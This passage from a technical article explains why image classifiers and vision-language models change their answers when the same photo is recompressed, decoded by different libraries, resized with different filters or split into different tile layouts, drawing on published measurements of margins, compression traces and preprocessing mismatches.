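where δ lists the change in each of the 150,528 numbers that enter the network, and the gradient ∇g lists how quickly the gap grows as each number rises. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the change in the gap. The label flips when this sum is negative and larger in size than m.

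For example, one brightness level in the red channel is about 0.017 at the network's input. If the gradient of the margin there is −0.5, adding one level narrows the margin by 0.0085. Seven such changes would reduce a margin of 0.057 to zero, but a margin of 2.9 would take about 340. In a real photo, many changes widen the margin instead, which partly cancels the effect of those that narrow it.

Dividing the margin by the size of the gradient gives a rough distance from a photo to the nearest change of label. If the gradient is steep, a small change to the photo can therefore alter its label even when the margin is large. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses this approximate distance to train networks with wider margins.

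The approximation is only good for small changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove an exact rule for changes of any size. A label can flip only if

m ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the raw scores. The most economical way to reverse a lead is to lower the first score by half the margin and raise the second by half, which makes ‖Δ‖ equal to m/√2. The photo with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.34 therefore needs a shift of at least 0.04, and the one with 0.90 and 0.05 needs at least 2.0.

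Kalita and Singh point out that checking the rule on data only tests the software, because the rule is a theorem. Data can show whether labels change because some photos have unusually small margins or because some have unusually large score changes.

### The confidence of photos whose labels changed

Cidon and colleagues measured MobileNetV2's confidence, the probability of its top label, on photos from five phones. When the network was right on every phone's photo or wrong on every one, correct labels tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones. When it was right on some phones' photos and wrong on others, correct and wrong labels had almost the same confidence, which was mostly low. Near ties between the top labels would produce this pattern.

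However, compression wasn't the only difference between those photos. Confidence is also only a rough guide to the margin, because high confidence guarantees a large margin but low confidence doesn't guarantee a small one. If the top label has a probability of 0.90, the second can have at most 0.10, so the margin is at least 2.2. If the top label has 0.36, the second might have 0.34, which gives a margin of 0.06, or 0.01, which gives a margin of 3.6.

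In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) shrank and cropped ImageNet's validation photos, saved them as JPEGs at quality 75 and classified them with OverFeat, a network from 2013. Compression raised the probability of the original label for some photos and lowered it for others, and lowered it slightly on average. The probability changed least for photos where it was already high.

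That last result partly reflects how scores are converted to probabilities. With two classes, lowering one class's score by 1 relative to the other's reduces its probability from 0.50 to 0.27, but from 0.99 only to 0.97. The result therefore shows that confident labels tend to survive compression, but not that their raw scores changed less.

A stronger test measures the margin directly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) kept the images the same and slightly changed the network, converting its numbers to 8 bits so it could run on phones. Conversions that kept the accuracy changed 2.4 to 4.1% of the labels. When a random photo whose label changed was compared with a random photo whose label didn't, the first had the smaller margin in 90 to 97% of comparisons for ResNet-50, depending on the conversion, and 92 to 96% for DeiT, a vision transformer. With one conversion tool, 84% of DeiT's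 changed labels came from the tenth of photos with the smallest margins.

When conversion ruined a network's accuracy, the margin no longer predicted which photos would change label. This fits the argument, because a large enough shift in the scores can overcome any margin. High-quality JPEG barely changes accuracy, so its effect should resemble that of the mild conversions. But this is an analogy, and repeating the measurement on recompressed photos would provide better evidence.

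### Near ties in newer models

A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, so a long answer contains many points where the most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested subtle changes to pictures, including double JPEG compression, exposure shifts and slight blur. When a change altered the final answer of Qwen3-VL-8B or Gemma-3-12B, the study examined where the model's responses to the original and altered pictures diverged, token by token.

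Of the 2,775 tokens where the texts diverged, 93.0% had a lead of less than 0.3 in probability, compared with 11.7% of the 88,071 tokens that stayed the same. The texts therefore diverged at about one in five of the choices with a lead below 0.3 and about one in 400 of the rest. These figures combine all the kinds of change, so they don't show the effect of JPEG alone.

Even highly accurate models can change their answers when an image changes slightly. On M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about pictures, GPT-5.5 answered 93.2% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 91.8%. Subtle exposure shifts changed 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude's. These shifts altered exposure rather than compression, and some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but the results show that near ties occur in larger, newer models as well as in small networks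 from 2018.

The margin can also shrink without changing the answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) added faint noise to pictures and found that vision-language models' margins shrank as the noise grew, even when the answers stayed the same. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found a similar effect for JPEG in small neighbourhoods around 100 photos, where the average margin of the correct class fell as quality dropped from 95 to 10. They chose only photos that the network had labelled correctly, so they could observe losses but not the gains that recompression brings to other photos.

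### Labels that flip from high confidence

Small margins don't explain everything in the phone data. Cidon and colleagues also found a noticeable group of photos with very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. A label with a probability of 0.95 in one version leads every other label by at least 2.9 in raw score, and that whole lead has to disappear before the label changes, so a near tie can't be the cause in such cases.

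The scores must have changed a lot, possibly because photos from different phones differ more than two compressed copies of one photo do. The gradient may also have been unusually steep for these photos, or the network may have responded to something specific in how a phone processes and saves its pictures. The outliers come from the five-phone test, so they don't show that recompression alone can change a confident label.

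### Compression traces as clues

A compression trace is a pixel pattern that a network can detect even when people can't. Suppose that most of the backpacks in a training set came from a shop that saved its photos at quality 75, and most of the purses came from a photo site that used quality 95. A network could then improve its score in training by recognising the quality. In full, the argument is:

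1. Compression traces survive preprocessing, and networks can detect them.
2. In the training photos, the traces are correlated with the classes.
3. Training rewards anything that helps to predict the class, so the network gives the traces some weight.
4. Recompressing a photo replaces its trace, which moves the scores towards classes that had the new trace in training.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues provide the best evidence that networks detect traces in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They tested 47 encoders, the parts of networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They recompressed ImageNet photos at quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full or reduced colour resolution, for six settings in all. They trained a linear classifier, which computes only weighted sums, to identify the setting from the encoder's numbers.

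The linear classifier was right more than 80% of the time with some encoders trained to match images with captions, the group that includes OpenAI's CLIP. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The classifier also did well with some encoders trained on ImageNet labels, mostly ConvNeXt models. It generally did worst with self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions. Each encoder applied its usual resizing and cropping, so the traces survived those steps. Most people would see no difference between these settings in most photos.

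But a network can carry information that has no effect on its labels. Ramos and colleagues therefore had each encoder label ImageNet photos by comparison: a test photo got its label from the 10 training photos whose lists of numbers were most similar to its own. They then varied how the training photos had been compressed:

| Compression of the training photos | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All the same as the test photo | Baseline |
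| Same as the test photo in the right class, different in all other classes | Higher |
| Different in the right class, same as the test photo in all other classes | Lower |
| All different from the test photo | Usually slightly below the baseline |
| Assigned at random | Usually slightly below the baseline |

The size of these effects varied widely between encoders. They were largest in the image-text encoders and smallest in the self-supervised ones.

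A mismatch in compression did little harm by itself, but compression mattered much more when it was correlated with the classes. In the most harmful arrangement, a photo of a backpack could be closer to purses with the same JPEG setting than to backpacks with a different one. Ramos and colleagues call these arrangements extreme because each requires a different training set for every test photo.

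### How training produces the sensitivity

To find where the sensitivity comes from, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, first measured how strongly JPEG settings are associated with classes in ImageNet. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to compression. On its own, this is weak evidence that the association causes the sensitivity, because the two groups of networks also differed in the amount of training data and somewhat in training method.

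Even these small values overstate the association unless they are corrected for chance. If JPEG settings and classes were unrelated, Cramér's V would still come out at about

√( (number of classes − 1) / number of photos )

because random variation never cancels exactly. For 1,000 classes and 1.28 million photos, that is 0.028. For the full ImageNet-21k, with nearly 22,000 classes and 14 million photos, it is about 0.04. The measured values are higher than this, so there probably is a real association, but a very weak one.

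A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 JPEG quality levels from 75 to 95 with two colour resolutions to make 22 settings, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 classes. Each training photo got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of p and measured how well a linear classifier could recover the JPEG setting. They also measured "distraction", the difference in accuracy between the most helpful and most harmful arrangements in the table above.

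Both rose with p. As the correlation grew strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test photos but rose on test photos compressed by the same rule as the training set. The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the class, which helped only when the test photos followed that rule. They also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which the experiment had tied to the classes. This suggests they had learned to rely on fine pixel patterns in general.

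In every ResNet-50 that the team examined, a linear classifier could accurately predict the JPEG setting from the output of the second of five blocks of layers. In the deepest layers, the setting became harder to predict in the network trained on the original ImageNet, but easier in the one trained with a strong artificial correlation. Early layers seem to pick up compression traces with or without the correlation, but the correlation affects whether later layers discard them.

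When p was 0, the JPEG setting could barely be recovered from the network. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the lack of correlation between class and setting. But the network had also seen every class at all 22 settings during training, which may have taught it to ignore compression.

The team also trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. All the pictures were saved at the same high-quality setting, so that setting could not have been a clue to their labels. The linear classifier still recovered the JPEG setting 29.9% of the time, and the distraction was 2.0 points, compared with 37.3% and 2.7 points for a ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet photos. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had copied traces from its own training photos. Networks may also acquire some of this sensitivity without any correlation between compression and labels.

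Correlation also cannot be the only influence on how much of a trace remains. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without strong random changes to the colours and sharpness of its training pictures, and the changes greatly reduced the traces. But some SigLIP models, which also learn from captions, carry less information about JPEG even though they were trained without such changes.

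### When compression gives the class away

Training sets with a very strong correlation show what traces can do at their worst. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained prototype networks on photos of 200 bird species. A prototype network labels a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, which is meant to make its reasoning easy to follow. The team picked 100 species at random and saved all their training photos at JPEG quality 20. They then tested the networks on photos compressed in the same way and on the original photos:

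| Network inside the prototype model | Trained and tested on original photos | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half the species compressed in training only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

When the test photos were compressed to match the training photos, the networks did better than networks trained normally, because the compression narrowed the choice to half of the species. Without that compression, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photos of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the species whose photos had been compressed in training. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

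Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compression as barely noticeable, but they used quality 20, which is below the range where viewers in KonJND-1k began to see damage. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a compression trace can affect a classifier, but not that an invisible trace would have the same effect.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found a correlation between JPEG compression and the label in GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its real photos are JPEGs from ImageNet, most of them at quality 96, and the compression is invisible at the settings used. Its generated pictures are PNGs, so a detector can do well by recognising JPEG compression.

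To see whether detectors did this, the team compressed the generated test pictures. Even at quality 95, ResNet-50 detectors called many more of them real. That alone wasn't conclusive, because JPEG might have erased the marks that an image generator leaves. So they took real portraits stored as PNG, which contain no such marks, and gave them to a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney:

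| File | Portraits correctly labelled as real |
| --- | --- |
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

Saving a portrait at quality 95 is close to the mildest compression in everyday use, yet it changed the label of at least 14.4% of the portraits. The changes went overwhelmingly in one direction. Near ties between labels would alone produce a more even mix of gains and losses, so the compression trace is the main cause here.

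When Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors on real and generated pictures all at JPEG quality 96, average accuracy on test pictures saved at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Later, *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compared detectors separately on compressed and uncompressed real photos, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tested them on a version of GenImage whose generated pictures have JPEG quality close to that of the real ones.

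### Whether weak correlations can explain everyday flips

ImageNet's classes are much less closely linked to compression than those of the birds or the generated pictures, so traces probably account for only a small part of the label changes in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The 2.7 points of distraction in the standard ResNet-50 are the difference between the best and worst cases, and both require someone to compress the training photos according to the correct label. Saving a photo at a new quality doesn't change the training set. This is closer to the case in which all the training photos are compressed differently from the test photo, where accuracy hardly fell.

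In the phone-photo experiment, instability averaged 5.1% across pairs of JPEG qualities. That figure comes from another network and measures something else, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many flips were near ties. But such a weak correlation is unlikely to have produced most of the flips.

A trace that only weakly favours one class can still change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied. If a new trace moves the gap between the scores by 0.1 towards "backpack", it overturns a lead of 0.06 for "purse" but only reduces a lead of 2.9 to 2.8.

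Counting flips by class would help separate the two explanations. If compression traces affect predictions, the classifier should assign more photos to the classes whose training photos were most heavily compressed as quality falls, and the same classes should gain in every new batch of photos.

Near ties can also be checked as an explanation by estimating how many labels they would change. Suppose that recompression shifts the margin up or down at random by a typical amount σ, and that ρ is the share of photos per unit of margin near zero. The share of labels that change is then about 0.4 × ρ × σ. If a tenth of the photos have a margin below 0.5, ρ is 0.2, and a typical shift of 0.3 would change 2.4% of the labels. Measuring ρ and σ on real files would show whether near ties can account for all the observed changes or whether traces are needed to explain the rest.

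Traces are a more likely cause in image-text models, which retain more information about compression. Their training data may also contain stronger correlations. In a large set of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found a Cramér's V of 0.255 between the topic of the caption and the camera and its settings. For example, football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. This figure doesn't measure compression, and it is hard to compare with ImageNet's 0.047 because the number of categories differs. But the camera interfered more with recognition in models the team trained on subsets with stronger correlations than in those trained on subsets with weaker ones.

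### Ordinary compression and adversarial changes

An adversarial perturbation can be as small as the errors from JPEG, but an attacker calculates it to cause a wrong label.

The fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, moves every input value up or down by the same small step ε, using the sign of the value's gradient to choose the direction, so that every product in ∇g · δ narrows the gap. JPEG's errors don't depend on the network's gradients, so many of their effects on the gap cancel. If all d input values have gradients of the same size a, the attack changes the gap by d × a × ε, while random steps of the same size typically change it by √d × a × ε. With 150,528 values, the attack's change is about 388 times as large.

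Suppose an attack is just strong enough to overturn the label with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. Random changes of the same size would typically move the gap by about 0.007, too little to flip even the photo with 0.36 and 0.34. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that this √d advantage holds for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear ones. Real gradients vary in size, which reduces the advantage, and JPEG's errors aren't truly random because they follow the picture's content. Still, the calculation shows why ordinary compression mostly changes labels that were nearly tied, while an attack can overturn a confident one.

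In 2016, JPEG compression looked like a possible defence against adversarial attacks. Dziugaite and colleagues altered photos with the fast gradient sign method, then saved them as JPEGs at quality 75. The OverFeat classifier's accuracy on the original photos was 58%.

| Size of the attack's steps | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
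| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

In one example, OverFeat gave a photo of an agama, a kind of lizard, a probability of 0.99 for the right label. After the smallest attack, it gave "rock crab" a probability of 0.93, so the attack moved the gap between the two classes by at least 14. JPEG compression brought the probability of "agama" back up to 0.96.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any pixel changes of the same size would work as well as JPEG's. They took the changes JPEG had made to each attacked photo, shuffled their positions at random and added them to the photo instead. Accuracy fell to 7%. JPEG's changes therefore helped because of how they were arranged, though the team couldn't explain exactly why. They also concluded that JPEG wasn't a sufficient defence, because larger attacks still worked after compression and were barely visible.

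Later work found further limits to JPEG compression as a defense. JPEG's rounding steps have no useful gradient, but an attacker who expects compression can replace them with a smooth approximation and calculate a change that survives the real encoder. The order of compression and attack also matters. Evans and colleagues found that compressing an attacked picture restored some accuracy, but that attacking an already compressed picture generally did more damage than attacking the original.

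Mild changes tend to alter a classifier's output more for attacked pictures than for clean ones. Kalita and Singh applied six such changes, including JPEG compression, slight rotation and blur, and recorded how much each picture's label and confidence changed. With attack steps of up to 2/255, the attacked picture was less stable than the clean one in 83% of random pairs. Low confidence was a misleading sign of an attack, because the classifier was less confident about the attacked picture in only 37% of pairs. An attacker who knows about the check can search for changes that also keep the label stable, but far fewer of those attacks succeed.

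## How decoding and resizing change the pixels from one file

The label changes described so far occurred after someone saved or altered a photo. A classifier's input can also change while the file stays the same, because programs differ in how they decode and resize it. In the formula f_k(R(D(file))), the decoding D and the rest of the preprocessing R can vary between programs even when the file and the network f are fixed.

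### Inside a JPEG decoder

Every JPEG decoder recovers the same coefficients from a valid file, but decoders differ in the three steps that turn them into red, green and blue values.

Decoders can first differ in how they compute the inverse cosine transform. Computing each value in a block directly requires summing 64 products, so decoders use shortcuts that need much less arithmetic. The shortcuts are mathematically exact, but decoders round the intermediate results, and faster versions round more coarsely. If the true value is 120.4, an accurate decoder returns 120, while one whose rounding has added 0.2 returns 121. The libjpeg library offers an accurate integer version, a faster but less accurate one, and a floating-point version.

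The decoder then enlarges the colour channels, usually from half resolution. Suppose two neighbouring Cr samples are 100 and 140, and each has to cover two pixels in a row. Simple upsampling repeats them, giving 100, 100, 140, 140. The smoother method, which libjpeg calls "fancy" upsampling, mixes three parts of the nearer sample with one part of the farther one, giving 100, 110, 130, 140. Because red depends on 1.402 times Cr, the two methods' red values differ by 14 levels at each of the two middle pixels. Colour changes more gradually than this across most of a photo, so the largest differences appear at the edges of coloured objects.

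The last step converts brightness and colour to red, green and blue. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between the software used to train networks and the software that later runs them, gives two versions of this step for YUV, the brightness-and-colour representation that video hardware uses. For red they are

R = round( 1.164383 (Y − 16) + 1.596027 (V − 128) )

R = floor( (298 (Y − 16) + 409 (V − 128) + 128) / 256 )

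The second version is faster because it avoids fractions. For a grey pixel with Y = 153 and V = 128, the first version gives 160 and the second gives 159. This form of YUV also has only 220 brightness levels, while an ordinary picture has 256 levels of grey, so at least 36 grey levels are lost in a conversion to YUV and back.

### Which codecs require exact output

The JPEG standard doesn't prescribe a single way to decompress a file, and its conformance tests accept small errors. The standards for the video codecs HEVC, AV1 and VP8 define decoding in whole-number arithmetic and require every decoder to produce the same result. They do this because the codecs predict each block from its neighbours, so a small error in one block would spread to the next.

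That requirement covers only the brightness and colour channels. A program still has to enlarge the colour channels and convert them to red, green and blue, and programs can differ in how they do both.

| Codec | What every correct decoder reproduces exactly | Where programs can still differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PNG, lossless WebP | The stored red, green and blue values | Colour profile, transparency |
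| HEVC, AV1, VP8 (in HEIF, AVIF and lossy WebP) | Brightness and colour channels | Colour upsampling, conversion to red, green and blue, metadata |
| JPEG | Only the coefficients | The inverse transform and everything after it |

### Fourteen versions of one library

In *Know Your Library*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme (2022) compared 13 versions of libjpeg, released from 1998 to 2022, and one version of libjpeg-turbo. They used each version to decode the same JPEG files, made from 1,000 colour and 1,000 greyscale pictures, and checked whether the pixels matched.

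With default settings, the 14 versions produced three different outputs for colour pictures. Version 6b matched libjpeg-turbo, versions 7 to 9 formed a second group, and versions from 9a onwards formed a third. All the versions gave the same output for greyscale pictures, so the differences came from the handling of colour. Version 7 introduced a new way of enlarging the colour channels, and the first two groups gave identical pixels when colour resolution was not reduced. Switching to the inverse transform that calculates with fractions raised the number of different outputs to six.

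The team reports the size of the differences as PSNR. The last column converts the median to a typical error per pixel value:

| What changes | Median PSNR | Typical error, in levels out of 255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| libjpeg 7–9 to libjpeg 9a or later | 90.3 dB | 0.01 |
| Accurate inverse transform to the one with fractions | 55.1 dB | 0.4 |
| libjpeg-turbo to libjpeg 7 or later | 49.0 dB | 0.9 |
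| Accurate inverse transform to the fast one | 46.1 dB | 1.3 |
| JPEG quality 90 to 95 | 36.3 dB | 3.9 |
| JPEG quality 75 to 90 | 34.8 dB | 4.6 |

Changing the decoder therefore alters the pixels several times less than a modest change in JPEG quality, but it alters almost every picture. Between libjpeg-turbo and the later libjpeg versions, 990 of the 1,000 colour pictures differed in at least one pixel. In the most affected 5%, the PSNR was below 40 dB, a level at which Beneš and colleagues say the differences can become visible.

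A network that detects very faint patterns can fail completely after such a change. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, the same team trained detectors to recognise pictures with a hidden message in their JPEG coefficients. A detector trained with libjpeg 7 was wrong on 30% of test pictures when they were decoded with version 7, and on 50%, no better than guessing, when they were decoded with version 6b.

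A detector trained with version 6b had an overall error rate of 29% whether the test pictures were decoded with version 6b or version 7. With version 7, false alarms rose from 29% to 44% and missed messages fell from 29% to 13%, so the two changes offset each other in the overall rate. Object classifiers rely mostly on larger features, so these results are a worst case.

### Five phones and two decoders

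The phone test by Cidon and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows how much decoder differences affect an ordinary classifier. An app on five phones loaded the same JPEGs, a subset of the Caltech101 collection of object photos, and ran MobileNetV2 on them. Instability across the phones was 0.64%.

The Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones agreed on every label and confidence value. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones also agreed exactly with each other, but not with the first three. The hash of each decoded picture, a short code that changes if any pixel changes, also differed between these two groups. With PNG files, the differences in predictions disappeared. Processor differences don't explain this pattern, because all five phones had different chips but fell into just two groups.

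The 0.64% is effectively a figure for one pair of versions, since there were only two sets of pixels. In the phone-photo experiment, the average for a pair of JPEG qualities was 5.1%, about eight times as much. This ratio is rough because the two tests used different photos and the paper doesn't give the number of photos the app classified. The lower figure for decoders is consistent with their smaller pixel differences.

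### Resizing with and without smoothing

Programs can differ more in how they resize an image than in how they decode it, because resizing can use many different filters. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, and bicubic resizing does the same over a larger neighbourhood, with weights that follow a cubic curve.

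Two libraries can also use the same name for different calculations. Pillow and OpenCV, the most common image libraries for Python, both have a bilinear filter for resizing. When Pillow shrinks a picture, it widens the filter to match, so every original pixel contributes. OpenCV's filter always averages the four nearest pixels, however much the picture shrinks.

When a phone photo's shorter side shrinks from 3,024 pixels to 256, a factor of 11.8, each new pixel represents about 140 original pixels. Pillow computes each new pixel by averaging a window of about 24 by 24 pixels, or roughly 560 in total. OpenCV reads only four original pixels, so fine patterns such as fabric or brickwork can turn into false stripes or speckles, an effect called aliasing.

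*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows an extreme case in which an artificial 6-by-6-pixel image is shrunk to 3 by 3. With nearest-neighbour resizing, Pillow produced an entirely black image and OpenCV produced an entirely white one, because the two libraries copied different pixels.

The filter also determines how much compression error reaches the network. Shrinking a phone photo was estimated earlier to reduce the typical JPEG error by a factor of about 12, but that estimate applies when the resizer averages all 140 pixels. Averaging only four reduces the error by a factor of two at most. Labels may therefore change more often between JPEG qualities when a service resizes without smoothing than when it smooths, though none of these studies tested that combination.

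*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) provides indirect support from three vision-language models that shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels. Adding blur and noise to the full-size picture had almost no effect on how often the models answered according to what the picture showed. When the same levels of blur and noise were added after resizing, that share fell to between 34% and 37% at the strongest blur.

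### Rotation tags, colour profiles and transparency

Some image loaders apply a file's metadata and others ignore it. This difference can change the classifier's input far more than switching decoders does. Photo viewers normally apply the metadata, so a person looking at the photo has no reason to suspect that a loader ignored it.

Phones often store a portrait photo sideways and add an orientation tag that records how to rotate it. OpenCV's standard loading function applies the tag, while Pillow rotates the image only if the programmer requests it. The same file can therefore reach one classifier upright and another sideways. Some file converters rotate the pixels and remove the tag, while others only remove the tag.

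Recent iPhones save photos with a colour profile for Display P3, a colour space with stronger reds and greens than sRGB, the usual standard on the web. A dusty red stored as (200, 100, 100) in Display P3 corresponds to about (215, 93, 97) in sRGB. The classifier receives the sRGB values if the program that loads the photo converts its colours, but the stored values if the program ignores the profile. The two red values differ by 15 levels, whereas JPEG decoders typically differ from each other by about one. Neutral greys have the same values in both colour spaces.

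PNG, WebP and HEIF can also store transparency, which JPEG cannot. A program that places a partly transparent pixel on a background computes

result = α × pixel + (1 − α) × background

where α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Take a product photo whose transparent background has stored values of zero. On a white web page, the product appears against white. A loader that simply discards the transparency gives the classifier the hidden zeros, and the background turns black. Saving the same picture as a JPEG forces some program to choose a background first, so a label that changes between the PNG and the JPEG may have nothing to do with lossy compression.

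Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-S benchmark and *SysNoise* both measure the effects of decoders and resizing, and *SysNoise* also measures those of colour conversion. Neither covers any of the three kinds of metadata.

### The accuracy cost of a mismatch

ImageNet-S contains ImageNet photos decoded by three programs and resized in six ways. Its most useful experiment trains one design, ResNet-50, separately on the output of each decoder and tests it on all three. FFmpeg, the third decoder, is a free video tool. *SysNoise* reprints the results (top-1 accuracy in %):

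| Trained with | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pillow | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.31 |
| OpenCV | 76.51 | 76.51 | 75.37 |
| FFmpeg | 75.73 | 75.66 | 76.32 |

Pillow and OpenCV are practically interchangeable here. Switching between either of them and FFmpeg after training lowers the score by 0.6 to 1.1 points, in both directions. The loss comes from the mismatch between the training and test decoders. FFmpeg's pixels are evidently no worse, since the network trained on them does well on them.

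The same experiment with resizing filters produced larger losses:

| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV nearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 75.35 | 74.07 | 72.17 | 72.09 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 76.68 | 76.44 | 75.27 | 75.25 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 76.00 | 76.06 | 75.99 | 75.97 |

A network trained on images smoothed by Pillow's bilinear filter loses 1.2 points when it receives images resized with OpenCV's bilinear filter, and 4.5 points with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour resizing. Networks trained on unsmoothed images lose much less when the filter changes, perhaps because they have already learned to handle aliasing.

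*SysNoise* covers more designs, with 26 ImageNet classifiers, four decoders and up to 11 resizing methods. It trained the classifiers with DALI, Nvidia's library for decoding and resizing pictures on graphics chips, then changed one step at a time. The losses are in percentage points:

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder, average loss | Resizing, average loss | Resizing, largest loss | Conversion to YUV and back |
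| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, quarter width | 48.96% | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.71 | 0.14 |
| MCUNet (for microcontrollers) | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.12% | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.43 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.13% | 0.57 | 1.18 | 2.84 | 0.26 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

Small networks generally lost more accuracy than large ones. For every network, the worst resizing method reduced accuracy more than the average change of decoder did, although ResNet-50's average loss from resizing was slightly smaller than its average loss from changing the decoder. Changing the decoder hardly affected the Swin transformers, but they lost about a point from the colour conversion, which barely affected the older designs.

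Much of the loss attributed to decoders may come from resizing. For ResNet-50, the average and largest decoder losses are both 0.98, so Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg must have given nearly the same accuracy, and only DALI's must have differed. DALI resizes images as well as decoding them. In ImageNet-S, a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 78.14% with DALI and about 77.40% with the other decoders and Pillow's bilinear resizing. Changing only the resizer to OpenCV's bilinear raised the score to 78.00%, closing most of the gap. Wang and colleagues describe these networks as trained with Pillow, but the accuracies of their MobileNetV2 networks match those in *SysNoise*, where DALI prepared the training pictures.

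The object detectors in *SysNoise*, which were trained with Pillow, showed the same pattern, losing at most 0.04 points when the decoder changed but up to 3.15 when the resizing method changed.

FFmpeg scored within 0.04 points of Pillow on the pretrained networks, but about 1.1 points lower on the ResNet-50 trained with Pillow. This discrepancy remains unexplained, though the researchers may have configured FFmpeg differently in the two tests.

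These classifiers date from 2015 to 2021, so their accuracy losses are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. The losses also understate how many labels changed. Switching from Pillow to OpenCV changed the Pillow-trained network's accuracy by 0.004 percentage points, or two photos out of 50,000. That difference could come from two changed labels or from thousands that mostly cancelled out.

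Phones often run quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that these networks were more vulnerable to changes of decoder and resizer than their full-precision versions, and became more so as the number of bits fell. Nearest-neighbour resizing did the most harm.

### Vision-language models and the tile boundary

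Vision-language models prepare pictures differently, so the same file becomes a different input for each. *HumanVQA* (2026) lists the defaults for several open models. PaliGemma resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and LLaVA-1.5 resizes it to 336 by 336. Llama 3.2 cuts the picture into up to four tiles of 560 by 560, and InternVL2.5 cuts it into up to twelve tiles of 448 by 448 and adds a small overview image.

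When a model splits pictures into tiles, a small change in a picture's size can change the number of tiles. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, changed the height or width of pictures by one pixel and gave both versions to seven open models. In half of the comparisons, this switched the model to a different layout of tiles or patches. The share of answers that changed between right and wrong was an average of 5.6 percentage points higher when the layout switched than when it stayed the same.

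In one example, a one-pixel difference in height reduced the number of tiles in MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four to two, and its answer changed from the correct "24" to "1". To separate the effect of the tile layout from that of the pixels, the team also made each model process the same picture in both layouts. In all four models tested this way, changing the layout altered more answers than changing the picture did, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

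Some converters trim a photo to an even width and height, because codecs that halve colour resolution handle even sizes more easily. If the trimmed size falls on the other side of a boundary, the model's prediction may change for a reason unrelated to compression, which could affect comparisons between file formats.

Scaling can also improve results. *ResVision* (2026) describes a rule for scaling each picture according to how much fine detail it contains. Across 29 benchmarks, the rule raised average accuracy by 0.73 to 2.66 points compared with using the original size, with no extra training. Published scores for a vision-language model therefore depend partly on its resizing rule.

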